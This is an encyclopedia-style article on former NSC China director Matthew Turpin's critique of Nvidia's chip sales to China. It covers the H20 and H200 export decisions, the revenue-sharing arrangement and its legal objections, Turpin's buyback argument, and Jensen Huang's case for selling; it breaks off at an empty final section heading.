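# Matthew Turpin's criticism of Nvidia and Jensen Huang over chip sales to China

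## Matthew Turpin, the H20 chip and the US decisions on selling it

Matthew Turpin is an American China specialist who served in Donald Trump's first administration as director for China at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He has publicly attacked Nvidia, the largest supplier of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for selling AI chips to China. Much of the dispute concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration stopped H20 sales, then agreed to allow them, then asked for 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers.

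Turpin came to the subject through the army, where he spent more than 22 years. According to his Hoover Institution profile, *Matthew Turpin*, he served in combat units, taught history at West Point, and ran crisis planning at US Pacific Command in Honolulu from 2010 to 2013. For the next four years he advised the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on China, and helped the deputy secretary of defence with a programme on military innovation and great-power competition. He retired from the army in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 he was the National Security Council's director for China and senior adviser on China to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issues export licences. He was formally a Commerce official until August 2019, according to an event biography, *Matt Turpin*. He therefore knows the licensing system from working in government, though he left three years before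 the AI chip controls began.

He is now a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and a senior adviser at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military and other customers. ITIF's *Matthew Turpin*, a profile from a Washington technology think tank, lists both posts. The 21st Century China Center's *Matt Turpin* gives his Palantir title as "senior counselor", which looks like a different title for the same job. Palantir has a commercial interest in how seriously Washington takes military competition with China, though it does not compete with Nvidia in chips.

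### Export controls and the design of the H20

US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence to sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides whether to grant licences, each of which allows a controlled product to be shipped to a given buyer. A licence requirement has the same effect as a ban for as long as the bureau grants no licences.

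AI developers need chips for training and inference. Training produces a model from data. The chips process huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers. This takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A chatbot writes its answer one word or fragment at a time, and each time the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, but does fairly little arithmetic on each one.

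That is why memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, often limits inference speed. Take a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a chip that moves 3.5 terabytes a second. The chip can read through the whole model 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 fragments a second, and faster processors would not help. (Operators usually handle many users' requests together, which spreads the cost of each reading and makes arithmetic matter more again.)

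The first US controls on AI chips, of October 2022, applied to chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the processing speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the rules so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip. The new main measure, "total processing performance", multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more, and a second measure, the score divided by the chip's area, extends the controls to smaller chips that buyers could combine.

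Neither measure counts memory bandwidth. Nvidia cut the H20's processing power enough to pass but kept its fast memory, which made the chip modestly useful for training and much more useful for inference. The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* includes a remark that Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, made to the Financial Times, that the H20 "excels at memory bandwidth beyond any current domestic Chinese chip". Training and inference have also become harder to separate since 2023, because developers now improve models partly by having them generate many answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

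### The licence requirement of April 2025 and the July reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs (Correct)* (2025) dates the notice to the following Monday, 14 April, when officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, had led the administration to consider the step. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its connection speed. The requirement therefore restricted features that the 2023 measures had left out.

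Nvidia had built the H20 mainly for China and had few other places to sell it. It first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion. NVIDIA (2025) reported in its results for the quarter that the final charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and supplies it had already committed to buy. Huang attacked the policy on the earnings call in May. Sternlicht (2025) noted in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* that Huang took care not to blame Trump by name.

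The administration changed course within three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) describes the reversal as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in a television interview the next day that the administration had included the H20 in its deal with China over magnets. He meant magnets made from rare earths, metals whose processing China dominates. China had restricted exports of these metals that spring, alarming American carmakers and arms manufacturers.

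Lutnick's explanation is hard to reconcile with the rule's security purpose. If the H20 was dangerous enough in April to need a licence, a supply of magnets did not make it less dangerous in July, though a government may reasonably decide that the magnets were worth the risk. According to ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, former officials and policy experts wrote to the administration two weeks after the reversal to oppose the sales. They included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

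### The revenue-sharing arrangement of August 2025

The US did not issue the licences until August, and it required Nvidia to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, a condition with no clear precedent in US export control. Fortune (2025) reported on 27 August that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had accepted the same rate for its own China chip and that the sales were to go only to approved Chinese buyers. At a press conference on 11 August, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

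The arrangement had a rate and a base to apply it to, but no published procedure for collecting the money, so it was never clear how the companies would pay. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the day after Trump's press conference that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and the legality.

Judging by its statements at the end of August, Nvidia probably did not regard the arrangement as a settled contract. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% of revenue but had not published a regulation codifying it. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company said it had received licences for certain customers in August but had not yet shipped any H20s or earned any revenue under them. Gordon reports that Nvidia also warned investors in the filing that a government request for a share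 of revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that faced no such demand.

One of the two main legal objections rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the modern licensing system and forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. If Nvidia had to promise 15% to get its licences, the promise looks very much like such a fee. The government could reply that the company pays on later sales and not on the application, but Trump's account that he named a percentage as his price for approval weakens that reply.

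The other objection is constitutional, because Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and not with the cost of any service to the exporter. A levy of 15% of revenue also rises with the value of the goods sold and not with the cost of a service.

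Two counterarguments have some force. The first is that Nvidia agreed to the payment, so it is arguably not a tax, although Nvidia could not get its licences otherwise. The second is that Nvidia's contractors make its chips largely in Taiwan. A chip that goes from Taiwan to China without entering the United States is perhaps not an article "exported from any State", even though US export controls apply to it. No court has settled either point for this arrangement, and it is unclear who would sue, since the two companies most clearly harmed had both accepted the terms.

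The administration defended the arrangement mostly as a good bargain. Trump called the H20 an old chip that China already had in another form, and said he wanted something for the country in return for approval. According to Gordon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China. These arguments do not answer the objection that the government had no power to sell its permission.

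Nvidia owed nothing at the end of August 2025 because it had no licensed H20 revenue to share. In November, Kress put H20 sales for the quarter ending in October at about $50 million, a tiny sum for the company. A 15 per cent share of that would be about $7.5 million, but it is unclear whether Nvidia paid even this much.

### Beijing's response and the move to the H200

The sales stayed small largely because China did not want them. In August 2025, Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were pressing local companies, particularly those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips. The officials cited security. American politicians had been discussing using tracking features and remote "kill switches" to stop smuggling, and Beijing asked whether the H20 already contained such features. Nvidia firmly denied that it did.

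China also had an industrial motive for discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, an essay against the export controls, Mueller treats the discouragement as part of the same policy as the $47 billion state fund that China set up in May 2024 to develop its own semiconductor industry. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but either way Nvidia now needed China's acceptance as well as a US licence.

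On 8 December 2025, some weeks after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Some accounts, including the Associated Press report in MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), date this decision to January 2026. The formal change came that month, when the Commerce Department began to consider H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

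The method of payment also changed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how the chips went through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff. The detour makes little commercial sense, but it has a legal rationale, because the government routinely collects import duties and the Constitution's ban covers only taxes on exports. A critic could still call this an export tax in disguise, since the chips enter the country only to leave it, but it has a much stronger legal basis than an "expectation".

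Approvals were slow, and deliveries took even longer. By May 2026 the bureau had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not yet formally approved the imports, MLex reported in *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, disclosed that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Deliveries then grew quickly, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

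### November 2026

The trade stopped almost as soon as it became substantial. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Ya Libnan reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had not withdrawn its permission. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) presents the halt as a step by the company. Caixin interprets it as a sign that the managers who had just taken over were more cautious about the Chinese market.

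The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over a network. Remote access had let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips that they could not lawfully buy. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The government was restricting remote access while still permitting direct H200 sales.

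Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned on 12 November, after press reports that he had a relationship with a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not confirm the relationship, and China denied trying to ensnare him. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying that input from senior levels of the US government had left it confident that his return posed no national security risk. The independent directors are still investigating the matter, and the board has set up a separate committee to oversee export controls.

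## Turpin's case against Nvidia's sales to China

Turpin made his case in *China Articles*, his weekly Substack newsletter. According to The Wire China's *Matt Turpin on Trump, Tariffs and Taiwan* (2025), it has avid readers among government officials and China specialists. On 17 August 2025, six days after Trump told reporters how he had settled on 15%, Turpin attacked Nvidia in a passage of *A Tale of Two Narratives* he introduced as "a short rant".

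In his essay, Turpin disputes Nvidia's claim that export controls damage American technological leadership, arguing that the company's own spending does more damage. His case is narrower than the usual one against the H20. He does not argue in the essay that the chip will help the Chinese army or speed up Chinese AI, or that Washington was wrong to take a share of the revenue. He wrote it before the H200 decision and Huang's resignation.

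### The cold-war premise

Turpin starts from the premise that the United States and China are already in a cold war. He first argued this in "Yes, This is a Cold War", an article for The Wire China in November 2021. He explained the term in a September 2023 written debate hosted by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, describing a cold war as a condition, not a strategy. It exists when two countries are deeply hostile to each other's view of the world and both know that neither can overpower the other. They therefore avoid fighting directly and compete in every other field, and the aim is to "outlast your rival and win without fighting". He added that the Chinese government had regarded American engagement, the policy of drawing China closer through trade and contact, "as an existential threat to the party".

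If that is right, a company cannot defend a sale to China by pointing to the profit, or to the goodwill that trade creates. The sale should be judged by which country it leaves better placed to last. In the August 2025 essay, Turpin argues that a country's power depends on its "technology stack", the layers of technology that work together to make useful things. The twentieth-century stack relied on combustion engines and assembly lines. The new one consists of batteries, electric motors, power electronics (the devices that control large electric currents) and software, which for him includes AI. He expects countries that have all four layers to set the international rules and the rest to follow them. He judges that the United States leads in software, trails China in batteries and motors, and is about level in power electronics.

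This is why he treats Nvidia's business decisions as a national matter. He calls the company's chips, together with the software that controls them, the backbone of the new stack, although his list of four layers has no obvious place for processors. (He says that he is still working the idea out.)

The cold-war premise makes chip sales matter more, but it is not by itself a reason to ban them. A country trying to outlast a rival might well want the rival to depend on its technology, which is roughly what Nvidia says selling would achieve. Turpin also has to argue either that the dependence would not last or that the chips would help China more than the dependence would hurt it. He comes closest to doing so when he discusses Intel.

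Some of his earlier work suggests why he would distrust licensed sales. In 2023 he and Robert Daly wrote a chapter for *Silicon Triangle*, a book on the chip industry, about how to limit the effects of China's "nonmarket behavior" in semiconductors, so he was treating Chinese chipmaking as a state project well before the H20 dispute. In September 2022 he told Politico, in an interview about restrictions on chips for Russia, that there was "absolutely no way" to detect chips passing from China over its long border with Russia. Although he wasn't discussing Nvidia, someone who believes that is unlikely to be much reassured by a licence that names an approved Chinese buyer, because the licence is only useful if the US can tell where the chips go afterwards.

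### Research spending and share buybacks

Nvidia provoked Turpin's criticism with a post on X on Friday 15 August 2025. The company wrote that the controls had had no effect on China and had "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership", and linked to a letter in the Wall Street Journal by Aaron Ginn, who runs an AI data-centre business. Turpin pointed out that Ginn's business has close commercial ties to Nvidia.

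Turpin replied that if Nvidia were really worried about American leadership and the research budget of its Chinese rival Huawei, it would spend far more on research and development (R&D). By his figures, R&D fell from 27.2% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and was heading for 9.9% in 2025. At the 2023 share, the company would have spent close to $36 billion on R&D in 2025, about the price of one of the most advanced chip factories. Meanwhile, by his count, it had spent more than $89 billion since 2023 buying back its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and tends to raise the share price. He concluded that Nvidia's leaders were putting the share price ahead of technology, and that this stifled American leadership far more than limits on who could buy the chips.

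Turpin's percentages match Nvidia's annual reports, but they are for fiscal years that end in January, so the 9.9% he took for a projection was already the result for the year to January 2025. He also described R&D as essentially flat, but his own numbers imply that R&D spending grew by at least 45%, because revenue more than quadrupled while the R&D share fell from 27.2% to 9.9%. Spending actually grew by about three quarters, from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. A chip designer's R&D share can be expected to fall when sales grow this fast, because a design costs much the same however many chips the company sells.

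The buyback total is more seriously wrong. Turpin wrote that Nvidia spent $25 billion on its own shares in August 2023, but that was the sum the board authorised that month for future purchases. The board authorised another $50 billion in August 2024. Those two sums, plus the $14.4 billion that he gives for the first quarter of 2025, come to just over $89 billion, so he seems to have added permission to spend to money spent. Nvidia's filings show purchases of a little under $60 billion between February 2023 and April 2025. (Turpin did warn readers that he might be wrong when he compared the total with everything Nvidia had ever spent on R&D.)

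His argument is weaker after the correction, but it still holds. Over those 27 months Nvidia still spent more than twice as much on its own shares as on R&D. It was not short of money for research, so the revenue it lost in China probably did not hold its research back. If the Chinese sales had gone ahead, most of the extra cash would probably have gone to shareholders too. This is the best point in the essay, and it answers the simplest version of Nvidia's complaint, that fewer sales mean less money for innovation.

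Turpin goes further, arguing from the figures that Nvidia had better uses for the cash. He quotes a report from Rice University's Baker Institute that advises companies to return cash to shareholders when their own projects would earn less than shareholders could earn elsewhere. He finds it "fantastical" that Nvidia could be in that position when leaders in its industry talk of needing trillions of dollars. But the supply of good chip engineers is limited, and a company may fund every project it thinks worthwhile and still have cash left over. Turpin partly anticipates this objection, saying that even if Nvidia could not have spent all the money on research, it could have spent a good part of it on expanding chip production.

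None of this shows that the controls are harmless, since they could hurt American leadership even if Nvidia is wasting its money. Nvidia's more serious claim, which Turpin summarises fairly, is that if it cannot sell in China, Huawei will lock in customers there and then expand abroad. Nvidia's buybacks have little bearing on that claim.

### Scarce chips and the cost of the controls

Turpin has a separate reason for thinking the controls cost Nvidia little. Customers want more chips than Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, can produce. Nvidia can therefore sell the chips it can't send to China to other customers, so Turpin writes that the restrictions "don't limit their revenues". He also notes that Nvidia's revenue more than doubled while the controls applied.

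This is false for chips that Nvidia had already built, as its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 showed. The argument is more plausible for future production while the shortage lasts, if chips for China would take up factory capacity that Nvidia could use for other products. The same test applies to the H200, which has buyers outside China.

The claim also fits badly with his accusation that Nvidia's leaders think only of the short term. If Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere, Chinese sales add nothing to this year's revenue, and managers who cared only about the share price would have had little reason to fight for them as Huang did. Either the sales bring in extra money, in which case the controls have a cost, or Nvidia wants them for its long-term position, as it says. Turpin could answer that investors also value the prospect of a Chinese market, but he does not make that argument in the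 essay.

### The comparison with Intel

Turpin cites Intel, once the world's leading chip manufacturer, as evidence that this kind of management ends badly. He traces the trouble to 2016, when Bob Swan, a career finance executive, became chief financial officer. Swan then ran the company from January 2019 to February 2021. Intel kept R&D spending flat while it raised dividends and buybacks, which overtook R&D spending between 2017 and 2018. It paid out nearly $60 billion to shareholders from 2017 to 2020. The United States ended up without a leading-edge manufacturer, and Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, to try to repair the damage.

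According to Turpin, Intel lobbied for looser export controls in 2017 and 2018 by arguing that China would become addicted to its technology and that this would be good for America. Turpin joined the National Security Council in 2018 and may well have heard the argument firsthand, though he cites no document for it. He is in effect warning that Washington has heard Nvidia's case before, from a company that was neglecting its own technology at the time.

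The comparison has several weaknesses. Intel's manufacturing problems began before Swan arrived, since the company had already announced a long delay to its next generation of chips in 2015. TSMC overtook Intel even though Intel spent several times as much on R&D, so a large research budget was evidently not enough. Intel's decline also does not show that the addiction argument was wrong, because Chinese computer makers kept buying Intel processors for years, much as the company had predicted. Turpin says that he is not forecasting an Intel-like collapse for Nvidia.

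Turpin blames "Nvidia's leaders" and does not name Huang in his own text. But he writes that no chief executive who expected to create world-changing products would "waste" revenue on buybacks, which points to Huang, who had run Nvidia since its founding in 1993. In effect, he accuses Huang of managing a nationally important company for the benefit of short-term investors. He does not accuse him in the essay of disloyalty or of wanting to help Beijing.

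### Bargaining with Beijing

In the same issue Turpin did object to a deal with China, but for reasons unrelated to chips. In the news roundup below the essay, he responded to a Bloomberg column about new American contracts for rare-earth magnets by advising the administration that a deal with Beijing now would "destroy these nascent efforts to make the United States self-sufficient". He presumably meant that American magnet makers had found investors and customers because Chinese supply had become unreliable, and that customers would have less reason to buy American magnets if a deal made Chinese supply reliable again.

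Lutnick had tied the H20 to magnets a month earlier. Most critics of that bargain complained that the United States gave up something vital to get the magnets. If Turpin is right, the magnets would also do some harm, because they go into electric motors, one of the four layers he wants the country to rebuild. He did not make this connection in his comment. It seems likely that he also opposed selling licences for revenue, but this is a guess, because he listed several reports on the 15% arrangement without comment.

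### Pottinger, Tobin and the letter of July 2025

Turpin put an article by Pottinger and Liza Tobin at the top of that week's reading list. Tobin was a China director at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. Unlike Turpin's essay, the article argues directly that the H20 sales are dangerous. Pottinger and Tobin wrote that H20s had been instrumental in building DeepSeek's model, and that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the chip bans his company's biggest challenge. They cited procurement records in which the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. They also complained that the revenue-sharing arrangement "effectively monetizes what was supposed to be a national security restriction". Turpin evidently thought the article important and probably agreed with much of it, but he added no comment of his own.

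Pottinger and Tobin had also signed the 28 July 2025 letter to Lutnick. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reports twenty signers, and Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025) names Peter Mattis, a former congressional staff director, as another. It is unconfirmed whether Turpin signed.

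The signers argued that at inference the H20 outperformed even the H100, which Nvidia may not sell to China. The Decoder reports that they expected the H20 to help China build autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. "This is not a question of trade," they wrote at the end of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*. Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and said it was inconsistent with Trump's AI action plan, which favours exports of American AI technology.

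The signers' case depends on what Chinese users would do with the chip, so it would weaken if China could make equally good chips at home. Turpin objects to how Nvidia uses its money, an argument that would hold even if the H20 had no military use. That argument cannot justify a ban on its own, since governments do not normally bar a company from exporting because it buys back too many shares. Anyone defending the controls on Turpin's grounds also needs the security argument made by Pottinger, Tobin and the other signers.

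### Turpin's own interests

Because Turpin brings up Ginn's ties to Nvidia, readers may ask about his own. He advises Palantir, which has a commercial stake in the rivalry with China, and he does not mention this post in the essay. His theory of the new stack also makes software companies look important. Other writers call it the electric stack, but Turpin insists that software belongs at the front of the name. Critics could add that China hawks gain influence as the rivalry gets worse, and that Turpin also gains newsletter subscribers.

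This is a fair reason to look for independent support for his account of how severe the rivalry is. It matters less for his argument about buybacks, which is partly right and which readers can check against Nvidia's filings. Self-interest also doesn't explain the essay very well. Much of it argues for American batteries, motors and factories, none of which Palantir makes. Palantir and Nvidia also announced a partnership in October 2025, so an adviser to Palantir has something to lose by attacking Nvidia in public.

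## Nvidia's case for selling and Huang's campaign for it

Huang argues that the export controls defeat their own purpose because Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, giving Nvidia's Chinese rivals the customers they need to become serious competitors. He argued this most forcefully in May 2025, a few weeks after the H20 licence requirement, and was still making a version of the argument to Congress in December 2026.

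### How the controls are supposed to backfire

At the Computex trade show in Taipei on 21 May 2025, Huang called the controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and the government support to develop chips faster. On Nvidia's earnings call a week later, he said that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was "clearly wrong". He also said on the call that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", a line Senator Ruben Gallego read back to him at a hearing in 2026 (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*).

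The argument depends heavily on software. Most programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the large stock of ready-made code that runs on it, rather than writing instructions for an AI chip directly. Each developer who uses CUDA finds faults and adds code, which makes the next developer more likely to choose Nvidia. Switching to Huawei means rewriting and retesting a lot of work, which few would do voluntarily. The controls force Chinese developers to do it, and Huang says China has about half of the world's AI researchers. After that, Huawei can sell its chips abroad with tested software, and popular Chinese models that anyone can download may run best on Chinese hardware. Huang has also argued that giving up such a large market speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

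This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the controls changed what China does. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry, having set up its first big national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. Huang can claim only that the controls sped up that effort and gave Chinese buyers a reason to cooperate.

In December 2026 Huang compared the situation with 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became the largest equipment supplier. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he wrote in remarks for two House committees that the United States could not "make the same mistake we made with 5G". He argued that if American suppliers stayed out, Huawei would have a protected home market in which to build scale and standards. The comparison is only partly apt, because although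 Huawei did grow strong at home before it expanded abroad, American export controls did not cause that. The big North American makers of network equipment had mostly collapsed or sold themselves to foreign rivals before 5G existed, and China favoured its own suppliers, as it can with AI chips whatever Washington permits.

### The Chinese military

Huang answered the security objection in a CNN interview broadcast on 13 July 2025, the day before Nvidia announced the H20 reversal. He said the United States need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because "they simply can't rely on it" when Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He added that China already had enough computing power for its armed forces.

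A threat to cut off supply gives the military a good reason not to design a weapon around a chip it will need to keep buying for 20 years. It gives the military much less reason to avoid chips already in a Chinese data centre, which keep working for years after the last shipment. The military could also use a model that a civilian company has trained.

The argument that the Chinese army will not depend on a supplier Washington can cut off is also hard to reconcile with the one about software. If the army avoids Nvidia for that reason, Chinese companies have some reason to avoid it too, and Beijing has strong reason to push them to do so. Huang could reply that companies care more about performance this year than about a possible cut-off later. Many probably do, but in August 2025 Beijing was pressing them not to buy.

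### Harm to Nvidia, to other companies and to the country

Huang often moves quickly between three claims that need different evidence: that the controls hurt Nvidia, that they hurt American companies in general, and that they hurt the United States.

The harm to Nvidia is the easiest to show. It lost inventory and sales when the H20 requirement came in, and Huang told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, in May 2025 that the company had walked away from $15 billion of sales. That month he also used his better-known figure, $50 billion, for the size of China's AI market, which is more than Nvidia would have sold there. In August he told analysts that China was a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year, but only if it could offer competitive products, so he wasn't estimating what the H20 alone would have earned.

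The evidence of harm to American companies in general is mixed. AMD lost sales of its own China chip. *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours a narrower set of controls, estimated that American chip companies would cut research spending by about a quarter if they lost the whole Chinese market. The estimate covers all chips, including ordinary ones for phones and cars, so it is of little use for judging the effect of losing H20 sales. It also assumes that research spending falls when sales do, which is a better assumption for most chipmakers than for Nvidia, given its tens of billions of dollars in share buybacks.

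Other American companies gain from the controls. Cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for scarce Nvidia chips, and AI developers compete with Chinese models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported a bill in late 2025 to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The AI developer Anthropic, like Nvidia, has a commercial interest in the policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China.

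The claim about the national interest rests mainly on the software argument and the 5G comparison. The $50 billion is nearly irrelevant to it, apart from the tax the government would collect. (Huang put the tax on the lost $15 billion at about $3 billion.) A country can sensibly refuse a sale that would make one rich company richer if refusing improves its security. The Nvidia post that provoked Turpin combined these claims in a single phrase about American leadership.

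### Weaker chips and better chips

The officials who defended the H20 sales in July 2025 mostly said the chip was not very good. Lutnick told CNBC that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chips. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and to sell its developers enough chips that they became "addicted" to American technology. Turpin attributes the same argument to Intel, including the word "addicted". Chinese officials reportedly found Lutnick's remark insulting, and the Financial Times reported that it contributed to their campaign against the H20.

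David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made the case more carefully, saying that the United States was not selling its latest chips but could still deny Huawei a huge home market that it would use to grow and compete globally. In November 2025, Bessent suggested that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, might be suitable for China in a year or two, once newer products had overtaken them.

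On this view, the chip has to be good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's but too weak to help them catch up with American developers. As Huawei improves, either the range between those limits shrinks or the United States has to keep selling better chips. If China cares more about independence than performance, there may be no suitable chip.

Huang's own argument had changed by December 2025. *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025) reports that on the day he met senators in Washington, he said Nvidia could not degrade chips to sell them to China, meaning that Chinese customers would no longer accept them. This is an argument for selling better chips, and it gives up the main reassurance that Lutnick and Sacks had offered for the H20. China is more likely to buy a better chip, but a better chip also helps Chinese AI more. Asked whether Beijing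 would let companies buy the more powerful H200, Huang replied, "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). Sacks, who defended the policy, said a few days after Trump approved the H200 that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

Thompson's argument for selling does not depend on the chips being weak. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he argued that Washington should let Chinese companies use chips made by TSMC in Taiwan while tightening the limits on chipmaking machines. If China depends on TSMC as much as the United States does, it has more to lose from a war over the island. This is probably the strongest outside argument for sales because it addresses self-sufficiency directly, by giving China the chips but not the means to make them. But it assumes that Beijing would weigh the loss of its chip supply heavily when deciding whether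 to attack Taiwan, and nobody can be sure of that.

### Huang's access to Trump

Huang lobbied in person, at first with little success. He attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April 2025. NPR reported that the administration then dropped its plan to restrict the H20, but it imposed the restriction within days. Senators have since said that the dinner cost $1 million a head. When Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned him, Huang denied paying for the dinner but said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

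Huang's next attempts went better. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant H20 licences. Huang, by then in Beijing, told Chinese state television about the decision, praised Chinese AI models at a trade fair on 16 July and met the commerce minister. When the licences had still not arrived, he met Trump again on 6 August. The Commerce Department began issuing them two days later, according to the Financial Times.

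The August meeting is the clearest evidence of Huang's influence, because Trump described haggling with him over the government's share. The July reversal is harder to attribute to Huang. Lutnick linked it to rare-earth magnets, and Sacks already agreed with Huang about Huawei. Huang probably helped persuade Trump that the H20 was a small concession, but the administration had a trade deal to make and might have made the concession without him.

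Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Huang wanted permission to sell a version of Blackwell to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers opposed this, and Trump did not raise it with Xi.

On 3 December 2025 Huang again met Trump, and the Taipei Times reports that they discussed export controls. Five days later Trump announced the H200 decision. Huang also met members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and pressed them to drop a provision that would make sales to China harder, according to The National (2025). The provision, from the GAIN AI Act that Microsoft and Amazon supported, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, credits Huang's lobbying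 for this, though the White House also opposed the provision.

In 2026 Huang kept talking to politicians privately but avoided questions in public. TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reports that he declined to testify to the committee in June and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters. Warren complained in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that he had found time for a trip to meet Xi and a private dinner with Republican senators. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that after Huang resigned in November, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The calls and the offer show how much the administration valued him, but they are not evidence of why it approved the chips a year earlier.

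### Replies to critics

Nvidia does not appear to have replied to Turpin, and nobody at the company seems to have publicly answered his point about buybacks. Huang has attacked people with Turpin's general outlook, in remarks that criticised their attitude without answering their arguments. On the technology podcast BG2 in September 2025, he said that self-described China hawks consider the label a badge of honour when it is "a badge of shame", and that there was nothing patriotic about it.

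The company was just as dismissive about diversion, the movement of restricted chips to Chinese users through smuggling or intermediaries. When Anthropic wrote in the spring of 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

### What Huang told Congress in December 2026

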